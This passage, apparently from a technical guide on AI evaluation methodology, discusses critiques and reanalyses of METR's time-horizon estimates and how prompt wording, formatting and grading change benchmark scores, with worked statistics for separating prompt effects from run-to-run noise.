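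As a simple check, Barry counted every task longer than 8 hours as an 8-hour task, which lowered recent models' horizons by 10–15%. A second method, SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation), adds extra noise to the task lengths, measures how much the horizon rises, and extends the trend backwards to estimate the horizon with no noise. This gave 7 hours 38 minutes for Opus 4.6. Barry puts the likely effect on leading models at around 30% but cannot rule out anything from zero to 60%. With the correction, four curves gave horizons between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes, much closer together than without it.

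Most of these changes lower the 50% horizon, so 12 hours was probably too high for tasks of this kind. All the resulting estimates stay within the published interval, though the one for Opus 4.6 comes close to the bottom of it, at 5 hours 20 minutes, if a tester drops the public tasks and corrects for noise. Barry thinks the choice of tasks adds more uncertainty than any choice of analysis.

### The critics and METR's replies

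Some critics object that the logistic curve fits badly, and METR largely agrees. In a January 2026 note on the method's limitations, Thomas Kwa of METR wrote that a spline, a flexible curve made of joined pieces, would be better. With only two parameters, the logistic curve cannot fit easy and hard tasks separately, so a model that gets better at very hard tasks can end up with a shorter 80% horizon. Kwa gave several reasons for keeping the logistic curve, including that it is easy to understand, there are too few tasks to support a much more complex curve, and METR has to refit it about 300,000 times to calculate its intervals.

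Others point to the shortage of long tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post from December 2025, counts only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most at the time, so solving one or two more would noticeably lengthen a model's horizon. Most of the 14 were cybersecurity or machine-learning problems, and OpenAI has said that it deliberately improves its coding models' performance on such work. A company could therefore lengthen a model's horizon by training it on these kinds of problems, without making it better at long tasks in general.

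Kwa agreed that the lack of tasks longer than two hours was becoming a problem. He replied that companies can train on anything a program can grade, and that a benchmark that did not overestimate real-world performance at all would need more realistic tasks than the companies' own training sets, which is hard to achieve. METR had given Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

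When METR (2026) moved to a larger suite in January 2026, its new estimates for 14 models generally stayed within the old intervals. But METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already describes the larger suite as nearly saturated. Adding long tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, another LessWrong post, gives the example of 50 new tasks that each take a person 32 hours. Having two people complete each task would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars, not counting the cost of writing the tasks.

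A deeper criticism is that a task's length leaves out much of what makes it hard for an AI model. Kwa reports that horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price, which should reflect the hours it takes, and a model's success rate, and Kwa did not know why.

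Variation of this kind can produce a threshold that does not correspond to any real task. For example, a suite might contain equal numbers of two kinds of task, and a model might always solve the first kind up to a length of ten hours but the second only up to half an hour. Its average success rate would be 50% for tasks between half an hour and ten hours long. A logistic curve fitted to these results would slope gently and might cross 50% at around two hours, where the model solves every task of the first kind and none of the second.

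### The October 2026 reanalysis

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, took up the problems of curve shape and varying difficulty together. They reanalyzed METR's results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks, and let each task have its own difficulty θ:

log-odds of success = α − βθ

θ = f(log t) + a family effect + a task effect

Here α is the model's ability and f is a flexible curve that converts human time into difficulty for AI models. The other two terms let a task be easier or harder than its human time suggests, one because of the task's family and the other because of the task itself. METR's method amounts to assuming that f is a straight line and that both terms are zero.

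The line was nearly straight over most of its length but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. For AI models, a 30-minute task in the suite was hardly more difficult than a 2-minute one. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore took much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model whose threshold falls in the flat region is near-threshold on tasks of very different lengths.

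They also tested whether repeated attempts at a task behave like independent draws from METR's curve. If the attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets would contain only successes or only failures, but 83% did. Across the whole range of models, as METR had found for GPT-5, a task's length leaves out most of what determines whether a given model always or never solves it. Extra attempts at the same task therefore add less information than their number suggests, so Nguyen and Fithian's method gives each attempt less weight when a model has made many at the same task.

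Nguyen and Fithian compared the methods by fitting each one to four-fifths of the task families and predicting the results on the rest. Their method beat the single-slope logistic curve, the best performer in Barry's comparison, on all 12 of their accuracy measures. Most of the gain came from GPT-4-era models, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the fitted curves were nearly identical, so the reanalysis does little to settle disputes about the horizons of recent models.

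When they rescaled their ability estimates, α, to match METR's chart, the estimates fit it almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than their own time horizons did. METR's figures may therefore be better as a ranking of general ability at software tasks than as literal lengths of time. A tester with an ordinary benchmark and no human completion times can still use the results of many models on the same tasks to estimate the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties. These estimates show which tasks lie near a model's threshold, but they don't give that threshold in hours.

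### Doubling times are sturdier than horizons

METR publishes horizons mainly to show how fast they grow, and this growth rate depends much less on the exact values. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines the effect of errors in the human times. METR treats these times as exact, although according to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of the tasks have no valid measured time and rely on an expert's estimate.

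Including the uncertainty in the human times widened the intervals on individual horizons by 14%. A systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between two people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3. METR also ignores failed human attempts, on the grounds that people often failed for irrelevant reasons. Counting them raised the horizons by 28–47%, since someone giving up after five hours is evidence that the task takes longer. But the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

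If every task really takes 2.3 times as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon is 2.3 times as long too. The doubling time would stay the same, because it depends on the ratios between horizons, which don't change. An error that grows with task length would be more serious. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which would make those tasks seem shorter than they are. Kwa credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with a similar worry. Most of the longer tasks have no measured human times, so a consistent error in their estimated times could make progress in 2025 look faster or slower than it was.

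METR has since added longer tasks, in an update published on 20 November 2026 as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new suite includes tasks that would take people far longer than any in the original, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), so the 16-hour warning from May applies only to the older suite. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task leading models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. Kwa had put the long-run doubling time at six to seven months.

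At the current pace, even if every horizon were off by a factor of 2.3, the date at which models reach a given length would change by only about four months. The update also covers work that a program cannot easily grade, where the results were weaker. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

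## Measure how far the score moves when the prompt changes

Every success rate and time horizon so far was measured with a particular prompt. If the tester in the running example changed "Question:" to "QUESTION:" in the template, the model might solve 93 tasks instead of 100. A prompt variant is a rewording or reformatting that leaves the task and its right answer unchanged. Prompt sensitivity is how much a model's score or answers change across variants, beyond how much they change when the same prompt is repeated. Many published measurements don't include repeated runs of the same prompt, so they mix the effect of the variants with run-to-run noise.

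### FormatSpread

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) introduced FormatSpread, a program that searches for the prompt formats on which a model scores best and worst. Their prompts contained an instruction, a few solved examples and a new question. They kept the words fixed and varied only punctuation, spacing, capital letters and list numbering. The table gives some of their format pairs, each from a different test set.

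| First format | Second format | Accuracy, first | Accuracy, second |
|---|---|---|---|
| passage: … answer: … | passage … answer … | 4% | 83% |
| input:: … output:: … (space after the colons) | input::… output::… (no space) | 42% | 62% |
| COMMENT: … ANSWER: … | comment: … answer: … | 61% | 71% |
| Passage : … Answer : … | PASSAGE : … ANSWER : … | 37% | 44% |

Using capital letters lowered accuracy on one test set and raised it on another. These are striking cases picked from many. With the same scoring method, only 11% of single prompt changes moved accuracy by 5 points or more.

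Testing hundreds of formats on every question would take too much compute, so FormatSpread concentrates on the formats that might be best or worst. It uses Thompson sampling, which keeps a Beta distribution of each format's possible accuracy, based on its successes and failures so far. In each round it draws a random value from every distribution, tests the format with the highest draw on a small batch of questions, and updates that format's distribution. Formats with little data have wide distributions, so the program still tries them occasionally. Half the attempts go to finding the best format and half to finding the worst. With 320 formats and 51,200 attempts, this method came within 1 point of the true spread (the best score minus the worst), compared with 4 points when every format got an equal share of the attempts.

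The largest gap between prompt formats was 76 points, for Llama-2-13B, a small open model. Across models, the median gap was 7.5 points with ten random formats per test set, about a tenth of the largest. For GPT-3.5, with 320 formats on each of 53 test sets, the median gap was 6.4 points, the mean 11 and the maximum 56. Llama-2-70B was more sensitive, with a median of 17.

A spread in scores means little without the number of formats tested, because each extra format could produce a new highest or lowest score. Going from 10 formats to 20 would widen the spread by at least 5 points on about 17% of the test sets.

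The prompt format also affected which model scored higher. When Llama-2-13B or Llama-2-70B led by at least 2 points with one format, there was a 14% chance that the other led by at least 2 points with a different format. In about three-quarters of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant. A tester who used only one format could therefore have reported either model as clearly better.

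### One character between examples

*A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested an even smaller change. Prompts for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, usually begin with several solved examples. The study tried 30 characters as the separator between these examples and changed nothing else.

| Model | Best MMLU score | Worst MMLU score | Mean ± standard deviation | Spread |
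|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.0% (new line) | 33.7% (&) | 39.8 ± 3.7 | 18.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.0% (!) | 41.5% (#) | 49.7 ± 5.7 | 23.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.2% (!) | 30.8% (?) | 43.4 ± 6.0 | 29.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80.2% (!) | 64.2% (closing bracket) | 73.7 ± 4.1 | 16.1 |
| GPT-4o | 78.6% (@) | 33.0% (?) | 69.3 ± 8.8 | 45.6 |

Run-to-run noise cannot explain gaps like these. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so even if a model had a 50% chance of answering each one correctly, the highest and lowest scores from thirty runs of a single prompt would typically differ by less than 2 points. Su and colleagues could put any of the models they compared in first place by choosing the separator.

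The spread still overstates the usual effect. When a question mark separated the examples, GPT-4o scored 36 points below its own average, and that one character accounts for more than half of the variance across all 30 characters. Few people would use a question mark this way. The effect also depended on the benchmark. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the spreads for the three smallest models were only 6, 2 and 10 points.

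### Write variants and check them

The procedure for any benchmark has five steps:

1. Write about ten variants of the prompt, using wordings and formats that people might really use.
2. Check that each variant keeps the task and its right answer.
3. Run all the variants on the same tasks, with the same model settings and grader.
4. Run the original prompt about as many times as there are variants.
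5. Report the mean, standard deviation, best and worst scores, and any change in the ranking of models.

A variant can change the template, as in the examples above, or the text of the task. *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) gives several versions of a problem about the cost of four apples at 3 dollars each and two oranges at 5 dollars each. One simply asks for "the total amount spent". Another is set at a farmers' market and ends, "A customer takes 4 apples and 2 oranges. What is the total bill?" Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got the first of these two right and the second wrong.

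One or two prompt variants are too few to measure how far a score moves. Thakur and colleagues tested roughly 13 variants per problem and counted the problems on which at least one variant changed a right answer to a wrong one, or the reverse. Testing a single variant, picked at random, revealed 30% of these problems. Testing five revealed 74%, and testing ten revealed 93%.

Reworded prompts need checking because a careless rewording can make a task harder or impossible. Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, had a language model replace words with synonyms throughout MMLU. In one question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, the model changed the right answer from "Hierarchy of needs", his best-known theory, to "Ladder of necessities". It also changed the wrong option "Expectancy-value" to "Anticipation-benefit". A student who knew the theory might well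 hesitate over the new wording. Synonyms lowered MMLU scores by 7.7 points on average across 23 models, while rearranging sentences lowered them by 1.6. Some of the larger drop probably comes from replacing technical terms.

Thakur and colleagues had a language model, but no human, check their variants. The most damaging change was expanding a problem into a series of smaller questions, which made 49% of correct answers wrong. Their example asks for the total thickness of four books, and the model Phi-4 replied that it had insufficient information. The part of this variant that they print contains none of the books' measurements, so Phi-4 was right if the full variant left them out too.

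### Repeat the original prompt as a control

Suppose a tester runs ten prompt variants once each on the 200 tasks of the running example, and the best scores 8 points higher than the worst. Ten runs of the original prompt would probably show about the same gap, so this result is weak evidence of a prompt effect. If the tasks' success rates follow Wang's Beta model, run-to-run noise alone gives each score a standard deviation of 2.5 points (the square root of 0.125/200). The expected gap between the best and worst scores also depends on the number of runs.

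| Runs of one unchanged prompt | Expected gap between best and worst |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3 points |
| 5 | 6 points |
| 10 | 8 points |
| 30 | 10 points |

Variances add, so the tester can subtract the noise:

prompt effect = √(s² − r²)

Here s is the standard deviation of the variants' scores, and r is the standard deviation of the repeated runs' scores. If s is 4 points and r is 2.5, the prompt effect has a standard deviation of √(16 − 6.25), or 3.1 points. With ten runs of each kind, both s and r are uncertain by about 25% in either direction, so detecting a small prompt effect requires more runs.

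Dalal, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging LLM Inconsistency to Boost Pass@k Performance*, tested the effect of prompt changes on single tasks. They used two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For each model, they chose a coding problem that it solved only some of the time, then had the model rewrite the problem in 30 ways and attempt each version 50 times. The rewrites could change the whole background story, for example from tiling a royal causeway to painting a spaceship. Experts found that 6% of the coding variants were not equivalent to the original, and the researchers excluded them.

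If wording had no effect, the number of successes for each version would follow a binomial distribution. At a success rate of 60%, for example, about 95% of the versions would score between 46% and 74% on 50 attempts. The actual success rates varied more than this, and chance alone would produce so much variation less than once in 2,000 experiments.

Dalal and colleagues also compared the effect of wording with the effect of help. On 25 versions of a coding problem, the average success rate was 60%. Adding a one-sentence hint raised it to 68%, and adding a step-by-step guide raised it to 87%. Some versions without help still had higher success rates than others with it. The study used very few problems, chosen because the models' results on them were mixed, so it shows that wording can matter to a reasoning model but not how often it does.

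A control is even more important when each variant gets only a few attempts. Suppose a tester checks a model's honesty by asking it one question 20 times in the original wording and 4 times in each of 26 variants. If the model answers honestly half the time whatever the wording, about three of the variants will get all honest or all dishonest answers by chance. Without the 20 repeats of the original wording, the tester might conclude that certain wordings make the model completely honest or dishonest.

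To estimate how much variation to expect, the tester can split the 20 repeats into five groups of four and measure how far each group's result lies from the average of the other 16 attempts. If the variants' results lie further from the original prompt's average than these groups' results do, wording probably matters, even when no single variant stands out.

### Best and worst scores can mean two things

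The mean score across the variants estimates how the model would do with a prompt picked at random from the same collection, and the standard deviation gives the typical effect of switching prompts. The best and worst scores give the range, but luck exaggerates both, because the top variant probably had a lucky run as well as good wording. The tester should rerun both variants and report the new scores.

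Thakur and colleagues find the best and worst wording separately for each problem. They count a problem as correct in the worst score only if the model gets every version right, and in the best score if it gets any version right. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, Phi-4 scored 93.4% with the original wording, 38.2% at worst and 99.2% at best. The gap between worst and best averaged 75 points across eight models and three benchmarks.

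Phi-4's 38% may be far from its score with any single style of prompt. A model that got each version right 95% of the time, independently, would get all 20 versions right on only 36% of problems. These scores resemble pass^k and pass@k, which differ widely even when the prompt stays the same. Thakur and colleagues ran the models at temperature zero to remove random variation between runs, but they answered each version only once and did not repeat the original, so they could not check how much variation remained.

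They also found that strong models lose more right answers than they gain when problems are reworded, while the weakest models often have a net gain. Much of this is arithmetic, since a model that gets 93% of the original problems right can lose up to 93 points but gain at most 7.

A benchmark average can hide prompt sensitivity as well as exaggerate it. In the running example, two prompts might each solve 100 of the 200 tasks, with only 70 solved by both. The score would be the same, but the result would differ on 60 tasks. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, studied this in four models and found that one template was rarely the best or worst for every question. On average, 54% of the variability on individual questions came from how particular templates combined with particular questions. Sadrieh therefore recommends measuring variation question by question instead of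 looking only for the worst template. A tester can do this by counting the tasks whose result changes between prompts and comparing that count with the number that change when the original prompt runs twice.

### Brittlebench

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tested eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, on a wide range of prompt changes. They grouped the changes into four kinds:

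- Word-level changes add typos or extra spaces, split or merge words, or delete common words such as "of".
- Padding adds five spaces, quotation marks or new lines at each end of the prompt.
- Augmentation adds a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase.
- Paraphrasing rewords the question, using GPT-4o.

Some settings were harsh. In the typo test, each word had a 50% chance of being targeted for a typo, which is far higher than the rate at which most people mistype words.

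The main results cover six multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, ARC, TruthfulQA, MathQA, LogiQA and GPQA. The table gives each model's average score with the original prompts and the number of points it lost to the most damaging change of each kind.

| Model | Original score | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
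| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.5% | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.7% | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 64.7% | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Each figure describes the worst change of its kind, so it overstates the typical effect. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 6.5 points when Romanou and colleagues inserted runs of extra spaces, but only 0.2 points when they added spaces around punctuation, and it gained 1.5 points when they padded the prompt with spaces. Putting quotation marks around the prompt caused the largest loss in the table, lowering Llama-3.1-8B's score by 21.6 points to 21.9%, about the same as random guessing.

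The losses also differed widely between benchmarks, which the averages don't show. The 95% interval for GPT-5's word-level loss ran from 4 to 17 points. GPT-5 used minimal reasoning in these tests, so its results may not apply to its normal use. When Romanou and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write out its reasoning before answering, its accuracy rose, but its average loss from three damaging word-level changes only fell from 2.8 points to 2.4.

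Their checks on the variants were fairly thorough. Three experts examined samples of the four riskiest word-level changes, and GPT-5 then judged 2,400 pairs of original and altered questions. It found only five pairs in which the change removed or altered something essential, for example by splitting the phrase "greater than".

These checks covered only the multiple-choice questions. The same changes are harder to justify in programming tasks, because a space inside a name is harmless in an English sentence but can break code. On HumanEval, a coding benchmark, word-level changes cut Llama-3.3-70B's score from 48% to 2% because the model copied the broken words into its programs, which then failed to run. On GSM8K, padding cut Qwen3-32B's score from 65% to 20%, while augmentation raised Llama-3.3-70B's from 54% to 66%.

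**Changes in ranking.** Romanou and colleagues ranked the six open models on each benchmark before and after each prompt change. The ranking changed in 63% of cases. Even a swap between two adjacent models with nearly equal scores counts as a change, and without repeated runs it is unknown how often noise alone would have caused such a swap.

The Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 when the order is the same, is more informative. Among six models, swapping two neighbours gives 0.94. When the prompts contained no solved examples, adding spaces around punctuation gave an average of 0.91, so the order barely changed. Adding new lines at each end of the prompt gave 0.63, about the value you get when one model falls three places.

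### Split the variance into task, prompt and noise

Romanou and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the prompt. They recorded a 1 or a 0 for each task under each prompt variant and, like Wang, split the total variance into variance between tasks and variance within tasks. Here the variance within tasks comes from running different variants rather than repeating one prompt. Their brittleness score is the within-task share of the total variance, which was about half for most of the open models and over a quarter for the commercial ones.

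The variance within tasks is an upper bound on the effect of prompts, because each variant ran only once and the variance therefore includes random noise. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving one task under every variant. On a second task, it always succeeds under half of the variants and always fails under the rest. With one run per variant, the variance within each task is about 0.25, even though the prompt affects only the second task.

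Several runs of each variant make it possible to tell them apart. If p is the success rate for one task under one variant, then

noise = average of p(1 − p) over all tasks and variants

prompt effect = average variance within tasks − noise

For the first task, p is 0.5 under every variant, so the noise is 0.25 and the prompt effect is zero. For the second, p is always 0 or 1, so the noise is zero and the prompt effect is 0.25. With only a few runs per variant, p(1 − p) underestimates the noise on average. Multiplying it by n/(n − 1), where n is the number of runs per variant, corrects this.

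Sampling noise could account for much of a brittleness score. Under Wang's Beta model, half of the total variance lies within tasks even when the prompt never changes, so a score of one half would be unremarkable for a model running at an ordinary temperature. Romanou and colleagues assume this noise was negligible because the models ran almost deterministically, and they say any remaining noise would mainly affect the commercial models. The bound is probably loosest for GPT-5, because users cannot set its temperature.

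### The Alice in Wonderland problem

Changing the numbers in a problem can affect the score even more than changing the words. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) used a short puzzle: a girl called Alice has some brothers and some sisters, so how many sisters does her brother have? The answer is the number of Alice's sisters plus one, counting Alice herself.

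In the first of four variations, Alice has 3 brothers and 6 sisters, so the answer is 7. In the second, she has 2 sisters and 4 brothers, so the answer is 3. The variations require the same reasoning and a person would find them equally easy, but they are not prompt variants in the strict sense because the right answer changes.

A June 2023 version of GPT-4 attempted each variation 60 times. It almost never solved the third and almost always solved the fourth. Noise cannot explain this, because the standard error of a success rate over 60 attempts is at most 6.5 points. The pattern persisted under three sets of instructions, including one with a request to think carefully. GPT-4's average of 48% over the variations and the main types of prompt combined very different success rates, so it does not mean that every attempt had an even chance of success.

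Nezhurina and colleagues then kept Alice's family but asked easier questions, such as how many siblings she has. Models that had failed the original puzzle did well, and the large swings mostly disappeared, so the models could handle the numbers and the family relationships separately. The low temperature of 0.1 may have pushed success rates towards 0% and 100%, although other settings gave the same main pattern.

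Reasoning models did better on average, but some models' scores still varied widely. On a version about friends instead of siblings, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 59% and o1-mini 53%, though they scored 97% and 90% on MATH-500, a set of much harder math problems. Scores for OpenAI's o3-mini and o1-preview varied only slightly. These models all date from early 2025 or before, and each puzzle had only four to six variations, so the results are weak evidence of how common such swings are in current models.

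### Whether middling scores move most

Comparisons between models do not show that prompt changes move scores near 50% the most, which is what we would expect if a new prompt acted like a small change in ability. In the *Brittlebench* results, original scores ranged from 43% to 82%, but every model lost 6.5 to 9.4 points under the worst word-level change. The synonym test by Kostić and colleagues suggests the opposite.

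| Model | MMLU, original | MMLU, synonyms | Loss in points | Loss in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 86.1% | 76.4% | 9.7 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5-mini | 80.0% | 70.7% | 9.3 | 0.51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.8% | 54.7% | 8.1 | 0.34 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 58.0% | 51.0% | 7.0 | 0.28 |

If replacing words with synonyms reduced every model's ability by the same amount, the strongest model in the table would lose about half as many points as the weakest. It lost more than that, possibly because some synonyms left questions without a clear right answer. A model loses a point on such a question only if it could answer the original, so a strong model has more points to lose.

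Comparing tasks within one model is a better test, since different models may react differently to a prompt. The tester can run the original prompt 20 times, use the first ten runs to group the tasks by success rate, and then measure how much each group's success rate changes between the other ten runs and the variants. Using the same runs for both steps would bias the result. Tasks that looked easy partly through luck would do worse under any new prompt, and tasks that looked hard partly through bad luck would do better, even if the wording had no effect.

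## Find out why the score moved

Suppose the model in the running example solves 100 of its 200 tasks with the original prompt but only 84 with a new template, and repeated runs rule out luck. There are three common explanations, each with its own test:

- The grader misread correct answers. If so, regrading the saved answers by hand brings the score back up.
- The model is near its threshold on many of the tasks. The losses then fall mostly on tasks that it already solved only some of the time.
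- The model is brittle, meaning that the new template disrupts it however easy the task is. It then also fails tasks that it used to solve every time.

More than one of these can be true. Checking the grading first makes sense because the tester already has the answers and grading errors would distort the other two tests.

### Graders that misread correct answers

Many graders follow simple rules. A program may search each reply for a pattern such as "The answer is B" and mark everything else wrong. Another method, log-likelihood scoring, compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the answer options and treats the most probable one as the model's choice, ignoring any written answer.

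In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) compared such rules with a model judge. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each. The judge, usually Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, received the question, the reference answer and the model's reply, and decided whether the reply matched the reference.

On ARC-Challenge, the small open model Gemma-2 scored between 25% and 90% under log-likelihood scoring, depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the judge marked written answers instead, the mean was 90% and the standard deviation was only 0.5 points. The ranking of four open models also became much more stable, with the average Spearman correlation between the rankings from two templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

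This comparison changed both how Gemma-2 answered and how its answers were scored. Gemma-2 wrote nothing under log-likelihood scoring, so the judge was marking new output rather than correcting earlier marks. The result shows that the scoring method caused the swings, but not how many correct written answers a rule-based scorer would have missed.

MATH, a set of competition problems, allows a fairer comparison because both methods marked written solutions. The rule-based grader extracted the final formula and checked whether it was mathematically equal to the reference. Rank agreement was 0.96 with either method, so a careful rule can work as well as a judge. A crude rule may work less well. The one used for NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, counted shared words, so "Fifty years" earned only half marks when the reference was "50 years".

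Crude rules can also put models in the wrong order. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), a technical report on a language model, reports that pattern matching scored Gemma-3-27B at 80% on MMLU and Qwen-3-32B at 79%. Human markers also gave Gemma 80%, but they gave Qwen 85%. The patterns had missed some answers in formats such as bold or boxed text.

Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artifact of evaluation. Their evidence supports this for benchmark averages, but less so for individual questions. Three people, rather than an automatic grader, marked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Gemma-2 answered 48% of the questions correctly under some templates and incorrectly under others. The average stayed fairly steady because gains on some questions offset losses on others.

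### Replies with no answer the grader can find

*Format Sensitivity Index* (Mehta, 2026) measured how often a grader could extract any answer from a model's reply. Four models answered questions from seven benchmarks, using five templates that differed only in formatting and the requested form of reply. Replies without an extractable answer counted as wrong.

The gap between the best and worst template averaged 76 points for Phi-4 but only 2 points for Qwen-2.5-72B. One template required JSON, a strict data format, with no extra markup, but Phi-4 began 85% of its replies to that template with a code-block marker. The grader could extract an answer from only 2.8% of Phi-4's replies to the template, and the model scored 0.7%.

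Across the whole study, when the share of parseable replies fell by 10 points, accuracy fell by about 8 points, after allowing for differences between models, benchmarks and templates. Some of the unparseable replies may have contained no answer for a better parser to recover, because Mehta cut every reply off after 24 tokens. That left little room for the reasoning that one template requested before the answer.

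When a grader marks unparseable replies wrong, the score is a product of two numbers:

score = share of replies parsed × accuracy on parsed replies

In the running example, suppose the grader parses 196 replies to the original prompt and marks 100 of them (51%) right. With the new template, it parses 164 and marks 84 (also 51%) right. Parsing failures could then explain the whole drop from 100 to 84, if the unparsed replies were right about as often as the parsed ones. The tester should still read the unparsed replies to check this.

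That assumption is risky because parsing often fails more on hard questions. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that, for the 8B version of Llama-3, pattern matching failed 0.1% of the time on ARC-Challenge, 16% on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and 25% on GPQA. A tester who saw scores swing more on the harder benchmarks could mistake a parsing problem for a threshold effect.

Model judges avoid most parsing problems but add some variation. In *JudgeSense* (2026), rewording a judge's instructions changed its verdicts more than repeating the same instructions did, and one judge contradicted itself on more than a fifth of identical prompts. Hua and colleagues found that ARC-Challenge scores for Gemini 2.0 Flash varied more across templates when the model marked its own answers (a standard deviation of 2 points) than when a GPT model marked them (0.5 points). The tester should use the same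 judge, with the same instructions, for every prompt variant.

Sometimes the grader works correctly, but the prompt doesn't ask for what the grader rewards. Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, asked models to predict the output of short programs, including some that crash. The standard prompt asked for a value and did not mention errors, and GPT-5.2 predicted the right error in 15% of the crashes. This rose to 81% when the researchers added an instruction to report errors, along with an example. The added text specified what counted as an answer, so the 66-point gain is not evidence that the model was near its threshold or brittle.

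### Does consistency come with mastery?

Once the grading is sound, the tester can ask whether prompt changes matter mainly on tasks that are hard for the model. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* that they do, and that a model that has mastered a task gives the same answer however the prompt presents it.

One study tested nine open models on 100 questions from each of six datasets, ranging from IMDB, where models classify film reviews as positive or negative, to GPQA. Each question appeared in 24 configurations combining two wordings, two or four solved examples, three levels of added noise such as random characters, and two temperatures. A question counted as consistent only if all 24 outputs matched. Across all pairs of model and dataset, the average score explained 92.4% of the variance in consistency.

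OpenAI's two open models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, are an exception. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, they scored within about a point of each other, but the larger model was consistent on 78% of the questions and the smaller on 56%. On MMLU, their scores differed by 6 points and their consistency by 40 points.

The overall correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because a high score partly forces the outputs to agree. A model that averages 97% on 100 yes-or-no questions, with 24 attempts at each, makes 72 errors in 2,400 attempts. Even if every error fell on a different question, the model would still answer 28 questions correctly every time.

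Ashury-Tahan and colleagues allow for this with a random baseline, which is the average score raised to the power 24. On IMDB the baseline was between 33% and 54%, while the models were consistent on 81% to 94% of the questions. But the baseline calculates pass^k from an average success rate, which is a mistake because a model's consistency would exceed it on any mix of easy and hard questions. Suppose a model always solves half the questions and solves the rest 94% of the time. Its average is 97%, so the baseline is 48%. The true share of questions with 24 successes is (1 + 0.94²⁴)/2, or 61%.

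Wang's Beta model, which describes how success rates typically vary between tasks, gives a fairer baseline. If a is the average score, the expected share of questions with 24 successes out of 24 is

(a/1) × ((a + 1)/2) × … × ((a + 23)/24)

| Average score | All successes, same rate for every question | All successes, Beta model |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 11% |
| 76% | 0.1% | 38% |
| 92% | 14% | 74% |
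| 97% | 48% | 89% |

In both columns, attempts at the same question differ only by chance, so the prompt has no effect. Consistency still rises steeply with the score. For the models' IMDB scores of 95% to 97%, the Beta model predicts that 83% to 89% of questions will be consistent, which is about what the study measured. The IMDB result is therefore not evidence that mastering a task makes a model especially robust to new wording.

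The fairer baseline also helps explain the exception, because it predicts a consistency of about 80% at a score of 94%. On BoolQ, gpt-oss-120b was close to that and gpt-oss-20b was far below it, so the smaller model is the unusual one. It may be brittle, or its answers may vary more from run to run. The study did not repeat any configuration, so its results cannot distinguish these two explanations.

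On average across questions, each setting explained at most about half a percent of the variance in correctness. The changes in individual answers could therefore be random noise, or they could come from particular combinations of prompt and question.

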